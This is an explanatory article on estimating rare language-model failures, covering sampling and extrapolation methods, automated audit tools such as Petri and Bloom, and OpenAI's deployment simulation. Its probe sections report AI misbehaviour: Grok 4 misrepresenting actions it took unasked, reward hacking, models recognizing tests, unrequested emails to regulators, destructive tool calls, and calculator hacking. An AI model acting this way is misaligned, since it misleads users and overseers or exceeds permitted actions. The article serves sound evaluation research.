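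Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A million uses would produce about ten failures, but a test of 2,000 runs would probably show none.

| Runs | Upper limit if no run fails | Chance of seeing a failure at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

Measuring a rare failure's rate takes many more runs than seeing the failure once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about 10 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures.

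A reported failure rate of 0.0 percent means little without the number of runs. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports a rate of 0.0 percent for attempts to get around an automatic review and states that the model made none. The upper limit on the true rate would be 0.3 percent if that result came from 1,000 samples, and 0.003 percent if it came from 100,000. They also cite an evaluation of a version of o4-mini in which none of 2,800 runs showed the failure, which puts the upper limit at 0.11 percent. Rounding can also hide failures, since 4 in 10,000 is 0.04 percent, which rounds to 0.0 percent.

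The rule of three also assumes that the runs resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. Replaying real conversations makes the prompts more realistic but does not lower the minimum detectable failure rate.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

Two models can both fail once in 100,000 answers but in different ways. One might always fail on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others, while the other might fail on any prompt once in 100,000 attempts. Repeating a single prompt would eventually reveal the second model's failure but would almost certainly miss the first's. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would correct the second model's failures but not the first's.

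Kim and colleagues found failures that depended heavily on the prompt. They took templates for school mathematics problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers, and counted a failure when the most common of several answers was wrong. On one template, about 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures were on problems containing the fraction 2/7. In one case, the model had to take 2/7 of 84 golf balls and answered 12 instead of 24. A test set without this fraction would miss most of these failures.

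A failure can also be rare among a model's answers to the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 63.9 percent, so testing one answer per request did not reveal the difference that repeated sampling showed between the two models.

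Grading errors could account for some of the increase. If a model grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63 percent of the requests would have at least one flagged answer from that error alone. But rare failures do accumulate over repeated calls, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) points out, and this matters for agents that retry a task.

The code example uses repeated answers to one fixed prompt. A company that sells a coding assistant also needs to know which other prompts lead to insecure code, and how often users write them. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

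### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst prompt is to cause a failure when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. They first measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the failure. This measurement can be informative even if no sampled answer fails, because the model's token probabilities show how likely it was to write a particular failing answer.

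They then convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, they assume

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The constants a and b come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in a million, for example, should exceed.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability p above 1 in 22,000, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 3,000. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are about 10 and 8, so making the prompt ten times rarer multiplies −ln p by 0.8. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will have a −ln p of about 5.1 or less, which is a failure probability of at least 1 in 167. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably contain no prompt that risky, but a deployment with a million prompts would contain about ten.

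The same forecast gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if every individual probability is low.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

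Most of these tests used the probability of one exact answer, which is easy to compute but covers only one of many ways to fail. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The team assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and did not test what happens when users change their behavior.

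A small test can lack an entire kind of prompt even when it is drawn from the same distribution as deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a test in which 0.32 percent of the prompts were specially optimized. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the 44 scores therefore usually reflects only the ordinary prompts, and its forecast of risk is too low.

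Schwarzer and Niekum also tried real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 63 (1.8 orders of magnitude). A missing kind of prompt always lowers the forecast, a curved tail can raise or lower it, and chance variation in the highest scores usually raises it.

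The researchers propose training the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to a straight line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. But a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by failing later in its reply. The researchers checked longer replies in one of their other tests and found no such shift.

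### Sampling where failures are common

A second approach uses a distribution in which failures are frequent, then corrects for the change. Importance sampling does this by giving each failure a weight:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ p(y)/q(y)

Here q(y) is the probability of a failing output y under the modified model, p(y) is its probability under the original, and the sum covers the failures among n runs. Suppose the modified model writes a particular failing line of code 10 percent of the time and the original writes it 0.001 percent of the time. In 1,000 runs of the modified model, about 100 will fail. Each counts as 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

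*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate output probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small language models, checking the estimates against more than 4 billion direct samples. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the output, did better than fitting a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolating from it. Both did better than direct sampling with the same budget, which would almost always have estimated the probability as zero.

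Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to prompts. Their program starts with random versions of a mathematics problem and gradually samples more of the names and numbers that appear in failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling for equal precision. It also separated models that would be hard to tell apart on a normal benchmark. On one template, the estimated failure rate was 0.0254 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often.

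This search has to find some failures before it can favor any prompts. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate, so the efficiency gains they report do not show how the method performs on the rarest failures. The search also requires a defined set of prompts, which a template provides but ordinary programming requests do not.

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample from a modified model that produces harmful answers more often. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, direct sampling would produce an average of one failure in every 20 sets of 500 samples.

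Logit-path extrapolation uses the modified model without weighting individual outputs. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version in varying proportions. The logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly linearly as the original model's share increased, as long as the rate stayed below about half. They could therefore measure failure rates in mixtures where failures were common and extend the line to estimate the original model's rate.

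Logit-path extrapolation was tested on harmful requests that the original model had refused in all 100 runs. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 runs. The method matched direct sampling at this task while using up to 30 times fewer runs. This result measures how well the method sorted prompts into two groups, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates were.

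### One batch of amplified failures

ALE builds a similar path from the fine-tuning itself. If training made a failure rare, reversing the change in token probabilities should make it common again. For each possible next token, the method calculates

ln p_α = ln p_base + α(ln p_base − ln p_tuned) − ln Z

where p_base and p_tuned are the token's probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and Z makes all the probabilities add up to 1. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Higher values push the probabilities further away from the fine-tuned model's.

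Too much amplification makes nearly every output fail, and the line bends before that point. ALE therefore first runs small batches that don't need grading at several values of α, measuring only how far the outputs move from the base model's. It then grades one batch at a value where the line still appears straight. In the secret-code example, that value was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 runs (12.1 percent) failed.

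A straight line also needs a slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, and the program can calculate how quickly each output's probability changes with α. The average of these relative changes over the sampled failures gives the slope, s, so one batch is enough. The estimated rate for the fine-tuned model is then

P_tuned = P_batch × exp(−(α + 1)s)

If s were 1.7 in the example, the estimate would be 0.121 × exp(−5.5 × 1.7), or about 1 in 100,000. If s were 1.5, the estimate would be three times as high. A small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate because the line extends so far beyond the data.

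Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and prompt, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them. Short programming expressions made up 29 of the 41 cases, and for these ALE used about 3,600 runs per case, of which 1,024 needed grading. In a similar set of 49 comparisons, 1,024 direct runs would have shown no failures in 30 of them.

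The test included only cases with at least five directly counted failures, so ALE's accuracy on rarer failures is unknown. All the evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code. ALE also requires token probabilities from two versions of the model, which developers have but customers of a closed model usually do not.

### When the modified model fails differently

Every method that uses failures from another model depends on the two models failing in similar ways. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example. Suppose a model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million, while its less safe version uses only "numbskull." Extrapolation from the less safe version would find the "numbskull" rate of 1 in a million but miss the "buffoon" replies, which make up 10 of every 11 insults.

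Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem when the model wrote whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows four of their 12 results. Its last column gives the share of directly observed failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Failure rate by direct count | ALE estimate divided by direct count | Importance sampling divided by direct count | Failures also seen in the amplified batch |
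|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 2.9% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 99% |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low because it can only reweight failures that appear in the batch. ALE came much closer because it needs only the slope to stay the same. When the amplified batch contained most of the relevant failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate. A developer can't use the last column to choose between them, since calculating it requires the direct count that both methods are meant to avoid.

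The second row also shows why someone should read the failures. The task was to convert a file to another format without running code hidden in it. In all eight failures from 100,000 direct runs, the program opened the file safely but did not catch an error caused by a malicious file. The benchmark counted these as security failures, although none showed unsafe loading. By the rule of three, the rate of working programs that loaded the file unsafely was below about 0.003 percent.

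Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate when the modified model produces plenty of failures. In a separate test, Reichherzer and colleagues increased the amplification and got an estimate 283 times too low for one case. At a lower amplification, a single output had accounted for 99.1 percent of the estimate, and that output did not appear in the new batch.

### Working up through more severe cases

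A third approach splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduce RareTrap, which does this for replies that run far too long or repeat themselves. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

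To estimate how often a reply reaches 20,000 tokens, RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest replies. It makes small changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the reply is still long enough, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It then keeps the tenth with the longest replies and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the prompts produce replies that reach the target.

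For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each contributing a factor of 0.1. In the final group, 33.5 percent of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have produced only about one such reply.

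RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial system. It also collects severe cases for a developer to inspect. For example, in nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning had used all the tokens, and the user would have seen no text.

These probabilities do not describe ordinary use, because RareTrap's prompts are synthetic strings of tokens generated from a second model's vocabulary. Changing that second model can change the estimates greatly. The estimated probability of severe repetition by Qwen3.8-27B was 5.0 percent with one model's vocabulary and 0.09 percent with another's. Developers can use the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, but not to predict how many customers will encounter the failure.

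Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations. In each one, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. The researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. The openly available models always gave their most likely answer, so their results measure only how rare failures are across prompts. The commercial models' answers also varied at random, so their results combine rarity across prompts with rarity across possible answers to the same prompt.

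RareTrap also needs a severity scale with useful intermediate values. Reply length provides one, but a line of code either uses the ordinary comparison or it doesn't. Without a measure of how close a safe line came to being unsafe, RareTrap could not gradually approach the failure.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Squared error, a common way to score these methods, can favor useless estimates. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If one method estimates zero and another estimates 1 in 10,000, the second has a squared error 81 times larger, even though the first estimate implies that the failure never occurs.

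Wu and Hilton therefore used a measure based on the ratio between the true rate q and the estimate p:

loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs. To deal with this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment required the true rates, which a developer would not have.

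Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−k) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the result finite, and k sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When k is near 1.5, an estimate ten times too high gives about the same loss as one ten times too low. Setting k to 2 and ε to 0 gives Wu and Hilton's formula. The loss is always lowest when the estimate equals the true rate, so exaggerating a known rate cannot improve a method's score.

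The choice of k changed which method ranked first. Parulekar and Liu compared one of Wu and Hilton's methods, which tends to overestimate, with their own, which multiplies conditional probabilities calculated from a model's internal activations. With k at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of three small models and tied on the third. With k at 2, Wu and Hilton's method did better because its high estimates avoided the heavier penalty for underestimating.

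A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer a method that tends to overestimate failure rates, while one deciding which failure to investigate first may not. Developers can compare a method's estimates with the true rates only for failures common enough to count.

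## Tests that provoke failures and tests that replay real conversations

A developer who suspects a failure can write a targeted probe, which puts the model in a situation where that failure is likely. In a newer method, developers take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. Probes show that a failure can occur and under what conditions, but the share of probes that fail depends on which situations the developer included. Replays estimate how often a failure will occur in ordinary use, if it is common enough to appear in the sample. When OpenAI tested replays on its own releases, they predicted the direction of most large changes but overall did no better than assuming nothing would change.

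### From sentence templates to simulated users

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, which applies a method from software testing to language models. Developers list the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and write small tests for each one. Some tests have a known answer; a program that rates reviews, for example, should call "I didn't enjoy the flight" negative. Others change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one passenger's name with another, or in a way that should have a predictable effect, such as adding "The crew was rude." Templates turn each test into many sentences, so developers get a separate failure rate for each ability, such as negation. Like the planted translation errors in ACES, these tests isolate one kind of mistake.

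Templates work best for short inputs with a clear right answer. A chatbot or agent may fail only after several turns, and in ways that are hard to list in advance. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic launched in October 2025, therefore uses one language model to test another.

In Petri, a person writes a seed instruction describing the situation to test. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target model calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviors such as deception. The first tests covered 14 models and found deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

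*Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers write seeds. They collect ideas from real incidents and other research, try rough drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. They sometimes include older models, which misbehave more readily, to check whether a seed works at all. Version 2.0 had 181 seeds. Two different auditors ran every seed on each model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript.

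Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. Its transcripts showed a pattern not visible in its score, in which it took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented what it had done when the user asked.

Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An add-on called Dish tests a model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, with the system prompt and tools it would have in use.

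### Bloom tests one behavior in many scenarios

Petri is mainly for discovering problems. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool of the same name that measures how consistently a model shows a behavior the developer already has in mind. The developer describes the behavior and can add example transcripts. One model works out what to look for and writes scenarios, a second plays them out with the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of runs that score at least 7. The current version of Bloom passes its scenarios to Petri's auditor and judge (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*).

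Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviors, so Gupta's team tested Bloom on models with known quirks. They gave a model hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users, and compared it with the same model without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself at a similarly high rate. On 40 hand-scored transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

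Bloom suits behaviors that a judge can recognize in a transcript. It is less suitable for checking whether code works or a mathematical solution is correct.

### Small changes to a probe can change its score

The auditor, the model that plays the user, can affect the score as much as the target does. In one of Bloom's tests, a target instructed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation scored about six points higher than the ordinary version with most auditors, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 was the auditor.

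Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found similar effects when they used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. They gave the auditor the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target's behavior on it. With one combination of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, although the target model was unchanged. The abstract alone produced most of the increase, probably because it gave the auditor ideas for provoking the behavior.

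Giving the auditor a real codebase had the opposite effect, lowering the score from 4.8 to 1.3 with one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 with another. Yet when Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave auditors real codebases, system prompts and tool definitions in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. When Slater's team tried the same resources in a different scenario, scores fell with three of four combinations.

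Petri's absolute scores therefore mean little. Anthropic notes that they depend on how many seeds could provoke a behavior, a number that is "largely arbitrary." Comparisons between models are more meaningful, but only if the whole setup stays the same.

Probes are better at showing which conditions lead to a failure. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made Petri's scenarios more realistic by having a copy of the target model criticize the auditor's messages before the target saw them. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

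The transcripts explain much of the difference. GPT-5.5's bad scores had come mostly from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator without being asked. It took them when it had evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no one to turn to. The realistic scenarios never combined these conditions. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was explicit, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually. A developer can use these details to decide what to fix, whereas the average scores show only that something changed.

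### Models that recognize a test

As with Anthropic's audits for sycophancy, a probe can underestimate a failure if the model recognizes the test. Ahlqvist's team showed each target model a Petri transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the Petri transcript half the time. Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10 percent of the time with ordinary scenarios and 26 percent with the improved ones. GPT-5.5's share rose only from 1 to 6 percent.

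Making a test more realistic can also lower the misbehavior score when the model is no better behaved. Petri 2.0 added a program that flags implausible messages for rewriting, and Anthropic revised many seeds. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3 percent in signs that Claude models had recognized the test. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities came later and were less obvious, so some models missed them. A developer who saw only the lower score could mistake it for an improvement in behavior.

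### Destructive tools among safe ones

Probes for agents can also reveal failures that a task-success score misses. *DynamicMCPBench* gave 24 models 750 tasks involving tools such as databases and file stores. Some tasks only require the agent to read data, but the server also offers tools that destroy it. Agents called a forbidden destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available.

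The benchmark's success score does count these calls, because a forbidden call fails the attempt and a task counts as solved only if all three attempts succeed. But 75 calls among 24 models is about three per model, so they can lower an average model's score by at most three tasks out of 750, or 0.4 percentage points. This is less than any model's margin of error. A destructive call also counts the same as any other failure, such as not finishing the task.

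The 0.9 percent rate, which the paper treats as reassuring, is less so for an agent that does many such tasks. At that rate, the chance of at least one destructive call in 100 independent tasks is 59 percent. However, the benchmark deliberately gives agents access to dangerous tools, so its rate can't be applied directly to ordinary work.

### How often a failure occurs in real use

A failure's prevalence depends both on how often each situation arises and on how often the model fails in it:

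prevalence = Σ P(s) × P(failure given s)

A model's overall failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each situation arises multiplied by how often the model fails in it. A probe estimates the second factor for the situations a developer has chosen. If a model fails 30 percent of the time in a situation that arises in one conversation out of 100,000, that situation contributes 0.3 failures per 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs in 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations is more than 300 times as common, but a probe with 100 runs would probably miss it.

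OpenAI's system cards include tests with hard prompts, which are real prompts that previously led models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports widely different results for GPT-5.4 on these prompts and on real ChatGPT conversations.

| Kind of content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
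|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 failed on the violence prompts about two and a half times as often as on the sexual ones, but in real use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. The model passed every hard prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still failed in about one out of 9,000 real replies.

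### The five steps of deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate prevalence by replaying conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply in software that resembles the real product.
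3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each category, and uses the share of failing replies as its forecast.
5. After the release, the team grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

The third step addresses the gap that led to the GPT-4o incident, where no launch test measured the failure. The fifth step lets the team check whether its forecasts were right, which few safety tests allow.

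The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of failure, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool results. A model grader labeled only the last reply in each conversation. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the failure rates may not apply to them.

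### Large changes were easier to predict than small ones

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with predictions from the hard prompts, which cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, 13 of the 27 changes in these categories' rates were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

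Three of the six large changes that the hard prompts failed to predict concerned extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. The simulation got only one large change wrong, predicting that sexual content would become less common in GPT-5.2 when it became more common.

Some of the correct predictions relied on very little data. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremism rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of one reply in 200,000.

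The forecast rates were also usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88. The rates from the previous model, GPT-5.2, correlate with them at about 0.87, so assuming no change would have done almost as well.

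### The forecasts did not beat an assumption of no change

The team had registered a stricter test in advance, which compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the rates from GPT-5.2. It scored each forecast by

loss = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures among N real replies. The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate, K/N.

The simulation had a lower loss than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. A test that reversed the signs of the category differences in every possible combination gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that the simulation did at least as well as its actual result in 66 percent of the combinations. The test therefore gives no evidence that the simulation was better than the old rates.

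The simulation did worst on fabricated facts, forecasting a rate of 127 per 100,000 when the old rate was 268 and the real rate was 322. Where rates barely changed between the two models, errors in the simulation often made its forecasts less accurate than the old rates. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the old rate did in three of the nine categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in eight of the 11 that changed more.

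Those eight wins overstate how useful the method would be in practice. The comparison includes only categories where assuming no change was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer doesn't know before a release which categories those will be.

The simulation had a lower loss than the rates estimated from the hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates.

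The team also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The original forecasts were not significantly better than either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was a drop from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7. The actual rate more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

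To find the cause of the errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time using conversations from its own release. If changes in what users asked had caused the errors, most of them should have disappeared. Most of the large errors remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulation and the real product. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

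The simulation was more successful at discovering calculator hacking. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the team later simulated that release, the automated audit found it. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before releasing the model. The old conversations didn't need to contain calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 wrote the new replies. But calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behavior, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find others.

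### Coding agents and outside testers

When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and at least 98.9 percent of conventional evaluations. Test recognition should therefore bias forecasts based on replays much less than it biases tests designed to provoke failures. A larger concern is that users may ask a new model for different things, especially if it has new abilities. The method also simulates only one reply, so it can miss failures that develop over several turns.

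Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that change, and an unreleased model could cause real damage. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services. When a model tried to tell a real run from a simulated one, it was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, close to guessing. Without this help, it was wrong 11.6 percent of the time.

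Outside testers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Failure rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to decide whether to release a model.

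### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI puts the lowest detectable failure rate at one in 200,000 messages. New kinds of failure must be more common than that to be detected, because an audit may miss a single example. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its audit of about 700,000 real conversations would find any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the team could rule out only new kinds of failure more common than about one in 35,000.

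A developer who suspects a failure rarer than the detection floor can write a probe to show that the failure is possible, then estimate its rate with the sampling and extrapolation methods from the previous section.

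## Individual checks, human ratings and targeted probes compared

Automatic checks, human ratings and targeted probes work best in combination. Suppose a model writes a million hospital discharge letters, and 100 of them contain a dangerous error such as a wrong dose. An automatic check can find most of the 100, but it also raises so many false alarms that the flags alone don't show how common the error is. People can sort real failures from false alarms, but they are slow and tend to overlook faults they rarely see. A targeted probe can reveal the failure in a few dozen runs, but only if the developer already suspects what triggers it.

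### Most flags are false alarms

A detector's sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs it leaves alone. Suppose a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity checks one million letters, 100 of which are failures. It flags 90 of the failures but also 9,999 of the 999,900 good letters, so only about one flag in 112 is correct.

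The detector's accuracy is still 99.0 percent. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.99 percent, because nearly all the letters are good. Overall agreement between model graders and people can mislead in the same way. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026), a small model graded 54 outputs for safety risk. It matched the human labels on 72.2 percent of them but mislabeled all 11 risky outputs. Answering "no risk" every time would have matched 79.6 percent. One person wrote all the human labels, and stronger graders may do better.

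False alarms can overwhelm a review team. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 model graders that each look for one kind of failure. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that these graders originally raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test cases, and only 24 of the flags were correct. The team then revised the grading instructions and changed some of the grader models. For 16 of the 21 kinds of failure, it also began to count a failure only if the same grader reported it in all of several runs. After these changes, the graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. The improvement may be smaller on new material because the team tuned the graders on these same cases.

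Under six of the new instructions, the grader ignores a single local instance of a problem and reports a failure only if the problem dominates the response. This is reasonable for prose style, and MagicSchool did not apply the rule to factual accuracy or student safety. The rule would be dangerous in a setting such as medicine, where a grader could ignore a wrong dose in an otherwise good letter.

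Requiring several graders to agree also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two detectors would both flag only about 100 of the 999,900 good letters. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. With that correlation, the two detectors would both flag about 2,180 good letters. In up to 28 percent of the study's comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored these shared errors.

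### Estimating prevalence from the flags

A developer who only wants to know how common a failure is doesn't need to find out which flags are correct. If θ is the prevalence, then

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

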